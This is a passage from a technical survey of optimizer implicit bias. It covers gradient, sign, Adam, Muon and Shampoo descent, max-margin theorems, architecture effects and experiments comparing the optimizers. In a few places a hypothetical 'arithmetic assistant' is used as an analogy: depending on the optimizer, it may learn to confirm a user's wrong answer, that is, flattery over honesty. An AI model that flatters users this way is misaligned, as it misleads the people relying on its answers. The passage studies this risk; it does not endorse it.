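Every point on this line has zero loss. Now start three optimizers at $a=b=0$ and let each take steps small enough not to overshoot.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its entry in the gradient. The entry for $a$ is always twice the entry for $b$, so the weights are $(2t,t)$, where $t$ grows during training. They reach the line when $5t=2$, at (0.8, 0.4). Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves both weights equally and stops at (2/3, 2/3). Largest-coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, which is always $a$, and stops at (1, 0).

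| Optimizer | $a$ | $b$ | Output on the new input (0,1) | What the solution minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Euclidean norm, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ |
| Sign descent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Maximum norm, the larger of $\lvert a\rvert$ and $\lvert b\rvert$ |
| Largest-coordinate descent | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\ell_1$ norm, $\lvert a\rvert+\lvert b\rvert$ |

The model, the data and the final loss are the same in all three rows, but the outputs on (0,1) differ.

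This example can serve as a caricature of the arithmetic assistant. Let $x_1$ measure the evidence that an answer is correct, let $x_2$ record that the user proposed it, and let the output be how strongly the assistant confirms it. The input (0,1) is then a wrong answer proposed by the user, and sign descent produces the assistant that confirms it most strongly. That ranking depends on the training input. If the training input were (1,2) instead, gradient descent would give 0.8 on (0,1) and sign descent would still give 0.67.

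### Why gradient descent finds the smallest solution

The first row of the table is an instance of a general theorem, which Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, set out along with its limits. In a linear model, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a weighted sum of those inputs throughout training. Suppose gradient descent reaches a perfect fit $w$. Any other perfect fit can be written as $w+v$, where $v$ has no effect on any training output and so is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to $w$. By Pythagoras,

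$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2$$

so $w$ has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the solutions. If the weights start somewhere other than zero, the same argument shows that gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Step size and batch size make no difference as long as training converges.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Gradient descent moves them straight to the nearest point on the line, and across many runs the outputs on (0,1) have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. Drawing weights from the same Gaussian and keeping only those that fit gives exactly the same distribution. Gradient descent therefore adds no bias of its own in this model, whereas sign descent does, because its outputs average 0.67. Very wide networks train almost like linear models, which may partly explain why Mingard and colleagues found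 such close agreement between training and random drawing.

An optimizer may use a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient before the weights are updated, and this changes which solution it reaches. If the preconditioner multiplies the entry for $b$ by four, the weights move along (2,4) and stop at (0.5, 1), and the output on (0,1) becomes 1. The theorem still holds for a fixed preconditioner, but with a version of the Euclidean norm stretched to match the preconditioner.

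The pattern in the table holds because a single example always pushes the weights in the same direction, but it can fail for other norms. Gunasekar and colleagues give a case with squared loss where an optimizer based on another norm does not reach the solution smallest in that norm, even with infinitely small steps.

### Optimizers as steepest descent

The three optimizers in the table are all versions of steepest descent. Given a gradient $g$, steepest descent takes the step $v$ that minimizes

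$$g\cdot v+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|v\|^2$$

The first term estimates how much the step changes the loss, and the second penalizes the size of the step. The optimizers differ in the norm that measures this size. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The maximum norm counts only the largest single change, so the best step moves every weight by the same amount, which gives sign descent. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the best step changes only the weight whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude.

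Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, point out that without the averaging, this divides each gradient entry by its own size, leaving only its sign. Adam is therefore roughly steepest descent under the maximum norm. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) suggests that this normalization may explain why Adam trains large language models better than SGD, because these models' gradients vary greatly in size between layers.

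Muon works on whole weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along different perpendicular directions. Muon makes all the non-zero singular values of each matrix's update roughly equal, which also affects the order in which a network learns features. An idealized Muon that makes these values exactly equal performs steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) explains that Shampoo, an older optimizer, reduces to the same update when its running averages are removed.

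### Margins in classification

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss used for language models. Once the weights put every training example in the right class, making them larger always lowers the loss but never to zero, so they grow without limit. Their direction converges, however, and it determines how the model classifies new inputs.

For a linear model and data that some linear rule can separate, Soudry and colleagues proved which direction gradient descent approaches. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, states the result as follows, with each label $y_i$ equal to 1 or −1. The weights converge to the direction of the solution to

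$$\min_w \|w\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i$$

This is the rule with the largest margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. Training arrives at it because the nearest examples come to supply almost all of the gradient as the weights grow. Unlike with squared loss, the starting weights eventually stop affecting the result.

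Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to steepest descent under other norms by replacing the Euclidean norm in the formula with the optimizer's norm. If (2,1) is the only training example and its label is 1, gradient descent approaches the direction (2,1) and sign descent approaches (1,1). These directions give the new input (−1, 1.5) scores of −0.5 and 0.5, so the two models put it in opposite classes. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, doesn't fit this pattern because the direction it approaches depends on its starting conditions and step size.

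Small implementation details can also change which solution an optimizer reaches. Earlier work had shown that idealized Muon maximizes the margin in the spectral norm. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that Muon as used in practice can instead approach the same direction as gradient descent. The practical version divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant, $10^{-7}$ by default, and then approximately equalizes the singular values in five rounds. When the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, the division no longer normalizes it, and the update becomes almost a fixed multiple of the gradient.

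However, the theorem concerns the very end of training. For the version without momentum, it requires a learning rate below one billionth if the largest training input has a norm of 1. Muon's spectral preference may therefore be the better guide to ordinary training runs. But that preference applies to classification, and *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) finds that Muon's bias takes a different form under squared loss.

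### How the architecture translates the preference

The norms above measure the size of the weights. In the linear model, the weights are also the coefficients of the function, so a preference for small weights is a preference for small coefficients. In other architectures, these two preferences differ.

Suppose we keep the same two-input functions but write each coefficient as a difference of squares:

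$$a=p^2-r^2,\qquad b=q^2-s^2$$

Start all four weights at the same value $\alpha$, so that $a$ and $b$ still start at zero. The new model can compute exactly the same functions as the old one. Its outputs on (0,1), after training on the same example, are:

| Architecture | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weights | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Squared weights, $\alpha=1$ | 0.39 | 0.67 |
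| Squared weights, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Squared weights, $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The gradient for $p$ is proportional to $p$ itself, so weights that are already large grow faster. When all the weights start small, $p$ grows much larger than $q$ before the model fits, and gradient descent ends up near the solution that largest-coordinate descent found earlier. Sign descent uses only the signs of the gradients, so the new architecture has no effect on it. The architecture's effect therefore depends on the optimizer and, in this case, also on the scale of the starting weights.

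The same calculation works for any number of inputs. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) show that gradient descent on this architecture approaches the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm when the starting weights are tiny, and the one with the smallest Euclidean norm when they are large. In their example, only 5 of 1,000 inputs affect the output and there are 100 training examples. Small starting weights lead to a solution that uses few inputs and predicts well, while large ones lead to one that predicts poorly.

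The preference has different effects in other deep linear networks, which stack layers with no nonlinear function between them. According to Vardi's survey, gradient descent on a fully connected network still maximizes the ordinary Euclidean margin, however many layers the network has. If each layer only rescales its inputs separately, the solution relies on few inputs. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, the solution relies on few frequencies. All three networks can compute every linear function, so the differences come from how gradient descent moves through their weights.

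*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) gives a similar result for one kind of nonlinear network, a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single input number. Gradient descent keeps the weights close to their starting values, and in this architecture that keeps the change in the network's function smooth. Among functions that fit the data, the network learns one whose difference from its initial function has as little curvature as possible. The distribution of the starting weights determines how heavily curvature is penalized at each input. With a common uniform distribution, the penalty is the same everywhere, and the change is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.

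### Removing the effect of the architecture

If the architecture acts by determining how a step in weight space changes the function, then it should have little effect on an optimizer that measures its steps by the change in the function. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive those probabilities are to the weights. With infinitely small steps, it follows the same path through the space of functions under any smooth, locally invertible reparameterization of the weights.

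Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, used natural gradient descent to test how much the generalization of ordinary gradient descent depends on the architecture. In one task, 20 of 1,000 inputs determined the correct class. With fewer training examples than inputs, ordinary gradient descent reached up to 90% test accuracy on two- and three-layer networks that rescale each input separately, while natural gradient descent performed at chance. Estimating the Fisher matrix from a much larger sample improved natural gradient descent's accuracy, but it remained below that of ordinary gradient descent.

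In another task the model had to fill in the missing entries of a matrix with a simple structure. Ordinary gradient descent succeeded when the model represented the matrix as a product of two or more others, because adjusting a factor to fit one entry also changes other entries in its row and column. Natural gradient descent changed only the entries in the training data. Kerekes and colleagues note that natural gradient descent may have an advantage when labels are noisy, and they don't conclude that it generalizes badly everywhere.

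Even with natural gradient descent, the architecture still affects the function the network computes before training. To measure that influence, Kerekes and colleagues initialized two-layer models to resemble six-layer models, then trained them with ordinary gradient descent. Changing the initialization had a negligible effect compared with the number of layers during training. At least in these linear models, the architecture mattered mainly by changing the path that training took.

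### A ranking of the influences

Gerbelot and colleagues rank the influences on which function a network learns. They put the architecture first, because it determines how weights map to functions. The geometry of the search, meaning the norm the optimizer uses in weight space, comes second. Other optimization choices, such as the starting weights, step size and batch size, come last.

The ranking is a judgement drawn from worked examples, not from an experiment that varied all three on a common scale. The examples, which all use gradient descent, are matrix completion, several kinds of linear network and infinitely wide ReLU networks. In matrix completion, varying how gradient descent ran changed the solution somewhat, and writing the matrix as a product changed it more. As evidence that the optimizer matters, the lectures cite comparisons of SGD with Adam and with another optimizer, in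 which final training error was the same but test performance differed.

Some of the lectures' own results fit the ranking poorly. The scale of the starting weights belongs to the lowest category, yet in the task with 1,000 inputs it determines whether the model learns anything useful. Natural gradient descent is another exception, because it can cancel most of the architecture's influence.

The lectures also use "architecture" more broadly than a comparison with random drawing does. They attribute to architecture any difference that appears when the architecture changes and gradient descent stays the same. Some of that difference may depend on the path gradient descent takes, so it could be optimizer-driven bias. The ranking is therefore compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD adds a good deal to what the architecture provides, and it does not support the claim that optimizers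 have only a second-order effect.

### Gradient noise and the identity function

In *Position*, Reizinger and colleagues stressed that networks computing the same function can respond differently to further training. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the identity* that SGD also favors some of these networks over others. They trained small linear networks to reproduce their input, using training targets that contained random noise. The simplest network multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, so it fits best when $uv=1$. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and ½.

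SGD quickly reached the curve $uv=1$ but did not stop there. It drifted along the curve until $u$ and $v$ were both 1 or both −1. On this curve, the average squared size of the gradient from a single example is

$$4(u^2+v^2)$$

This equals 8 when both factors are 1, and 17 when they are 2 and ½. To a first approximation, SGD's finite, noisy steps act like an extra penalty on the squared gradient. The penalty grows with the learning rate.

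The penalty also correctly predicted what happened in larger networks. When some outputs were noisier than others, the first layer stretched the corresponding directions in proportion to the fourth root of the noise variance. These layers have residual connections, so a network with all its weights at zero also reproduces the input perfectly. SGD generally did not find that solution, but the weights collapsed to zero once the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices. As with the squared weights, this did not change the set of possible functions.

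Learning rate and batch size, which the lectures rank last, can thus influence which of many equivalent networks SGD finds. Every solution in the experiment computes the identity, so it does not show SGD choosing between different functions. The internal differences between solutions could affect what a model learns in later fine-tuning, but Arditi and colleagues did not test this. They also leave momentum and adaptive optimizers such as Adam as open problems. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank change to them. Because that change is also a product of two matrices, LoRA would be a natural place to look for the collapse.

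### Which assumptions fail for large transformers

The max-margin theorem requires data that the model can classify perfectly. Ordinary text does not meet this requirement because several next tokens are often plausible, so no model can bring the loss to zero. A small fine-tuning dataset may come closer, since a large model can memorize it.

Even then, training would take far too long to reach the limit. Vardi reports that the distance from the max-margin direction shrinks roughly as $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes a trillion. Networks with squared weights can converge even more slowly. Gerbelot and colleagues describe a case in which the predicted preference for few inputs appears only once the loss has fallen to about $10^{-1700}$, far below the smallest positive number ordinary computer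 arithmetic can represent. Slow convergence does not rule out good generalization, though. Shamir proved that gradient descent on a linear model achieves a decent margin on most of the data long before it converges.

Transformers also fall outside the class of networks that the theorems cover. For some nonlinear networks, gradient descent is known to approach a point that meets the basic conditions for a maximum margin, although it may not be a true maximum. The proof applies only to networks whose outputs all grow by the same fixed power when all the weights are scaled up together. Networks with residual connections, including transformers, generally lack this property. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks as poorly understood. With squared loss, even for a single ReLU unit, there is no non-trivial function of the weights that gradient descent always minimizes, though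 the norm of its solution is at most twice the smallest possible.

Most of the theorems also assume very small steps. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is unstable at solutions where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$, so a larger learning rate rules out some solutions that the small-step theory allows.

For fine-tuning, the most important assumption is about the starting weights. They have no influence in the max-margin limit, but a short run from pretrained weights stops far from that limit. Squared loss may be a better analogy, since gradient descent then ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. If so, an assistant trained on examples that fit both honesty and flattery would learn whichever rule requires the smaller change from its pretrained weights, and the optimizer's norm would determine which change is smaller.

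## Changing the optimizer while keeping architecture and data fixed

The theorems about implicit bias cover linear models and a few simple networks. To learn what an optimizer contributes in other networks, researchers train the same architecture on the same data with two optimizers and compare the results. If the two tend to end at different functions, at least one of them has a bias of its own, because random drawing gives the same baseline for both. The comparison cannot show how far either optimizer departs from that baseline.

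### What makes a swap informative

Each optimizer needs its own learning rate. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one small network with a rate of 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam. If both used the same rate, one would probably train poorly, and the comparison would then reflect bad tuning rather than the effect of the optimizer.

Even well-tuned optimizers learn at different speeds, so after the same number of steps one may fit the training data better than the other. Comparing them at the same training loss removes this difference. Comparing them after a fixed amount of training is also reasonable because it shows what a developer gets for a given budget, but it doesn't separate the effects of an optimizer's speed from those of its inductive bias.

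Runs with the same optimizer also differ, because the starting weights and the batches are random. This randomness made the arithmetic assistant's behaviour vary a good deal from run to run, so one run per optimizer is weak evidence of the optimizer's effect. Starting both optimizers from identical weights makes the comparison more precise.

The test set must also include cases where the candidate solutions disagree. If every user in the test set were right, we would learn nothing about honesty from swapping the arithmetic assistant's optimizer.

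### Main effects and interactions

An optimizer's effect may depend on the architecture. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small image transformer, to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested both models on photographs corrupted by noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds.

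| Architecture | SGD | Adam | Change from SGD to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.9% | 28.5% | −3.4 points |
| ViT-S | 49.2% | 54.1% | +4.9 points |
| Average | 40.5% | 41.3% | +0.8 points |

The optimizer matters for both networks, but in opposite directions. Its main effect, which is its average effect over the architectures, is therefore only 0.8 points and understates how much the choice matters. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is about 8.3 points, far larger than the variation between seeds.

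The interaction is so large that no single number can describe how much the optimizer contributes. The table is less reliable for judging the effect of architecture, because ViT-S has twice as many weights as ResNet-18 and went through the training data 300 times instead of 100.

### Strong features first, or all at once

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain how two optimizers can learn the same features in a different order. They start with a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. The correlations between the training inputs and the target outputs form a matrix. Each singular value of this matrix, $s$, measures the strength of one feature, an independent pattern that links inputs to outputs.

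Let $\sigma(t)$ be the amount of a feature that the network has learned by time $t$. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

The factor $\sigma$ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. A feature the network has barely learned therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. Learning a feature takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong features first.

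Spectral descent, the idealized Muon without momentum, gives

$$\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,\,s)$$

Every feature now grows along the same curve until it reaches its own strength $s$. This takes time $\sqrt{s}$, so weak features finish first.

Take two features with strengths 4 and 1, and let gradient descent start with $\sigma=0.001$ for both:

| Optimizer | Time | Amount learned of the strong feature ($s=4$) | Amount learned of the weak feature ($s=1$) |
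|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 3.96 | 0.02 |
| Gradient descent | 5.8 | 4.00 | 0.99 |
| Spectral descent | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The times are not comparable between optimizers because their steps differ in size, so the relevant comparison is the order in which they learn the features. Gradient descent goes through a long period in which it has learned almost nothing but the strong feature, whereas spectral descent never does. Dragutinović and colleagues call gradient descent's gradual build-up a simplicity bias, where "simple" means using few features rather than having a short description. The formulas also assume uncorrelated inputs and tiny starting weights already aligned with the features.

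Both optimizers finish with the same function in this example. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) finds a similar agreement inside the network. The task was to write a target matrix as the product of two trainable ones. Gradient descent and Muon without momentum took different routes, but as the starting weights were set closer to zero, both approached "balanced" solutions, in which the two factors are aligned and equal in size. The evidence is calculations and simulations, not a full proof.

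Optimizers that take different paths through training can therefore still reach the same solution. They can reach different ones if training stops early, or if learning one feature leaves little training signal for learning another. The learning-rate schedule also matters. Rhee and colleagues point out that Muon's steps do not shrink near a solution, so it keeps jumping back and forth across the solution and settles only if the learning rate falls.

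### A digit and a bright pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a nonlinear classifier. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the image by the digit's shape, the pixel or both. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD and with full Muon, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer.

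To find out which feature a network relied on, they gave each test image the wrong pixel. A handwritten 7, for example, had the pixel that belonged to 6. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD still favored the digit when they trained for ten times as long.

Both networks still represented both features. Simple classifiers trained on the last hidden layer could recover the digit and the pixel under either optimizer. The networks differed in how much each feature influenced the output. The linear theory doesn't explain this final difference, because it predicts that both optimizers end with the same feature strengths. In a classifier, though, the first feature to grow can lower the loss so far that little gradient remains for the second.

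The team varied the pixel's brightness and, for each brightness, recorded the highest accuracy a network reached during training, measured on images with a digit and no pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. A brighter pixel is a stronger feature, so learning the strongest feature first favours the digit until the pixel becomes the stronger of the two, and then favours the pixel.

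A similar reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. Models trained with SGD relied on the digit more than those trained with Muon or Adam when the pixel was dim, but lost that advantage as the pixel got brighter. So the effect of the optimizer depends on the data, and neither SGD nor Muon is the safer choice in general. The peak accuracies also somewhat overstate how well all the optimizers would do in practice, because a developer without a pixel-free test set wouldn't know when to stop training.

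These tasks test features and rules, not values. By analogy, SGD might produce a more honest arithmetic assistant than Muon if an answer's correctness were a stronger feature in training than whether the user had proposed it, and a less honest one if the user's proposal were the stronger feature. In a pretrained model, the strength of each feature would depend on the starting weights as well as the examples, and the pixel experiment gives no way to measure it.

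### One shared rule or many separate ones

A network can fit its data by learning one general rule or by memorizing many special cases. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input sources and seven outputs to distinguish the two. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network had to map each number to a target vector that was the same for every source and output. Each source had its own encoding layer and each output had its own decoding layer, but all the data passed through one shared layer in between.

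Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. SGD and spectral descent both fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the 35 pairings it had never seen. Its shared layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task requires. The shared layer trained with spectral descent had a much higher effective rank, meaning that it made substantial use of many more independent directions.

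The likely reason is that a shared rule receives gradient from every pairing that uses it, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a rule that serves one pairing. Spectral descent removes this advantage by equalizing the sizes of the updates. The experiment used spectral descent, not full Muon. Kerekes and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used natural gradient descent to fill in a matrix.

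The team did use full Muon on a two-layer transformer that learned to continue sequences moving around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. A step of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on, while a step of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The transformer trained with SGD did almost as well on −2 as on 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly on −2. The one trained with Adam also seemed not to generalize from 2 to −2. Leaving out −1 instead, or adding attention heads, led to the same contrast between SGD and Muon.

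The contrast may come from attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. For a simplified, linear form of attention, Dragutinović and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns one head at a time, while spectral descent learns all of them together. In the circle task, SGD's solution relied mainly on one head, while Muon's used both more equally. Related steps may therefore have ended up in separate heads.

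The researchers tried to impose the missing order. Presenting the steps to Muon in stages did not help. Gradually switching on the weights head by head helped AdamW (a common variant of Adam) learn the unseen step, though success varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order in which parts of a network learn affects which rule it finds.

However, SGD's advantage disappeared after several ordinary changes to the model. The original transformer had no layer normalization or feed-forward layers and trained on squared error. When the team added layer normalization, added feed-forward layers or switched to cross-entropy loss, neither optimizer appeared to learn the unseen step. SGD also struggled when the heads were smaller. Standard language models use normalization, feed-forward layers and cross-entropy, so the circle task is weak evidence that SGD would give them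 more general rules, though it is better evidence that the optimizer's effect depends on the architecture.

### Evidence that Adam learns richer features

In other experiments, optimizers that learn many features at once do better. Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on data in which one class forms a single cluster of points and the other forms two. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight line separates them reasonably well. They analysed a two-layer ReLU network under simplifying assumptions such as unlimited data and a linear loss. They proved that gradient descent finds a straight boundary based on one input coordinate, while Adam without momentum, which is sign descent, finds a bent boundary that uses both informative coordinates. In simulations with limited data, the bent boundary improved test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

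The difference between optimizers was much larger when they reversed a misleading feature at test time. They put a red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green patch on images of 1 and 2, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. They trained with each optimizer until the loss fell to 0.005. When they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 86% for Adam and 66.6% for SGD, whose network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of those images. The experiment matched the training loss and used a test set on which the colour and digit rules disagree, which are two of the features that make an optimizer swap informative.

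Another experiment also compared the optimizers at matched loss, using five seeds and a task with yes-or-no inputs. A combination of eight inputs determined the correct label, and one other input agreed with the label 90% of the time. Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and SGD reached 89.6%. When the networks instead started from PyTorch's default weight distribution, Adam reached 97.3% and SGD reached 95.6%, which reduced the gap between them by about four fifths.

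Despite Adam's advantage, networks trained with it can still rely on misleading features. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle where it did worst. A ResNet-18 trained with SGD scored 0.8%, and one trained with Adam scored 14.2%, so both mostly followed the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the scores rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. As with the bright pixel, the networks had represented the vehicle even though their outputs largely didn't depend on it.

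The same team also fine-tuned pretrained models on two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks. Each benchmark contains a feature that usually, but not always, goes with the correct answer. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of examples where it was least accurate, as a mean and standard deviation over four runs.

| Benchmark | Task | Misleading feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
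| Waterbirds | Tell land birds from waterbirds | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA | Recognize blonde hair | Gender | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI | Relate one sentence to another | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | Recognize toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |

On the image benchmarks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The differences on the text benchmarks are large, but the tuning was uneven, with two learning rates for Adam and only one for SGD. SGD's accuracy on CivilComments was almost 11 points lower even when averaged over all groups. The model trained with SGD may have learned the task less well, in which case the gap is weak evidence about which features SGD leads a model to use.

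### Evidence that Muon's features are more robust

Ruan and colleagues extended the comparison to Muon and to language models. On the spoiled photographs, Muon reached 32.2% with ResNet-18, barely ahead of SGD, and 55.8% with ViT-S, 1.7 points ahead of Adam. They also trained GPT-2 models on web text and measured their perplexity on text with typing errors. Perplexity falls as a model assigns higher probability to the correct next token. The smaller model, with 124 million weights, had a perplexity of 37.9 when trained with Muon and 39.7 with Adam. A model almost three times as large showed a similar gap, but in a single run.

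To test whether the features were useful for other tasks, the team froze the image networks and trained new linear classifiers on top of them for satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat the other optimizers in all eight combinations of network and task. For the language models, the team fine-tuned all the weights on instruction-following data, using Adam in every case. Models pretrained with Muon still reached lower perplexity. The pretraining optimizer can therefore affect the result of fine-tuning through the starting weights, even when the fine-tuning procedure is the same.

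These comparisons used separately tuned learning rates and, except for the larger GPT-2, three seeds. But they compared networks after the same amount of training rather than at the same loss. Muon often trains faster, so part of its advantage may come from having learned more by the time training stopped. The "Muon" networks were also trained partly with SGD or Adam, because Muon does not apply to every kind of weight.

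The paper's theorem does use matched loss. It considers a linear classifier whose classes fall into groups, much as breeds of dog belong to the wider class of dogs. Each input has a component of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a component of strength $b$ that identifies its own class. With $n$ classes per group, the ratio of the separation between groups to the separation within them is

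$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}$$

for versions of the optimizers without momentum. If $a=b=1$ and there are 100 classes in each group, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam's classifier mainly separates dogs from other things, while Muon's devotes relatively more to separating one breed from another. At the same training loss, this gives Muon the larger average margin, measured here as the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest. Muon also beats gradient descent except when the loss is extremely small. The proof applies when the number of groups and the number of classes per group are both large.

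### How far the results conflict

The studies agree more than their titles suggest about what the optimizers do. SGD relies more on the strongest feature, while Adam and Muon spread learning over more features. Whether spreading helps depends on which feature gives the right answers on the test. SGD did badly on the coloured-patch task because the misleading feature was dominant and easy to learn. It did well on the digit-and-pixel task, where the misleading feature was initially the weaker one.

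The two papers on Muon also use "transfer" to mean different things. Ruan and colleagues trained a new classifier or fine-tuned the whole model before testing it on a new task, and a network with many features is more likely to have some that this further training can use. Dragutinović and colleagues tested unseen pairings and steps without further training, so the network had to apply the right rule already. Muon could plausibly be better at the first kind of transfer and worse at the second.

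Findings conflict on whether high effective rank in a network's internal activity is a sign of good features. Ruan and colleagues treat it as one. In ViT-S, effective rank averaged 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. Yet Adam beat SGD on corrupted photographs with this architecture, so rank alone cannot explain robustness. In the task with seven sources and outputs, only the network whose shared layer had the lower rank generalized.

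### Forgetting and the choice of optimizer

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that optimizers influence what kind of solution a network finds, not just how quickly it finds one. They want researchers to design optimizers for properties such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting, even if they are somewhat slower. Fine-tuning strengthens their case, because developers usually can't change the architecture of a large pretrained model but can change the learning algorithm.

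Their main example is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network learns new ones. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo (the older relative of Muon) separately, and started all three from the same weights in each of ten trials. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average performance across all three tasks. The team attributes this to less forgetting, because they had stopped training on each task at the best test result.

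In a second experiment, the network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. Shampoo also caused forgetting, but the network kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

Pascanu and colleagues attribute the advantage to Shampoo's preconditioner. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for interactions between weights. They suggest that this avoids unnecessary changes to the weights, so the network stores each task in fewer directions and leaves more room for the next. The networks trained with Shampoo did have a lower effective rank. Ruan and colleagues found the opposite for Muon, even though Shampoo without its running averages makes the same update as idealized Muon.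 The discrepancy may be due to the very different networks and tasks in the two studies. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

They also raise an objection to their own position: rewriting the model may achieve anything that a new optimizer can. Suppose a positive weight $\theta$ is written as $\phi^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps trains $\phi$. If $L'(\theta)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$, then $\phi$ changes at the rate $-2\phi L'(\theta)$, and so

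$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\phi\,\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-4\theta\,L'(\theta)$$

An optimizer that works on $\theta$ directly and multiplies its gradient by $4\theta$ follows exactly the same path as training with squared weights. Both versions favor a few large weights, as in the two-input model. A developer could therefore attribute this bias to either the architecture or the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues accept this but think some biases are easier to build into the optimizer.

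The equivalence complicates separating the architecture's influence from the optimizer's. Drawing $\phi$ from a Gaussian makes values of $\theta$ near zero more common than drawing $\theta$ itself from a Gaussian. The two descriptions can therefore have different biases from the architecture, and so different biases from the optimizer, even when training takes both from the same starting function to the same final function.

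## What singular learning theory says about which solution is preferred

Rewriting a weight as a square changes how much of weight space each function occupies. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, uses these volumes to predict which solutions a learner will prefer and how that preference changes with more data. Its theorems concern Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, so they describe an idealized learner, as random drawing does.

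### The posterior over weights

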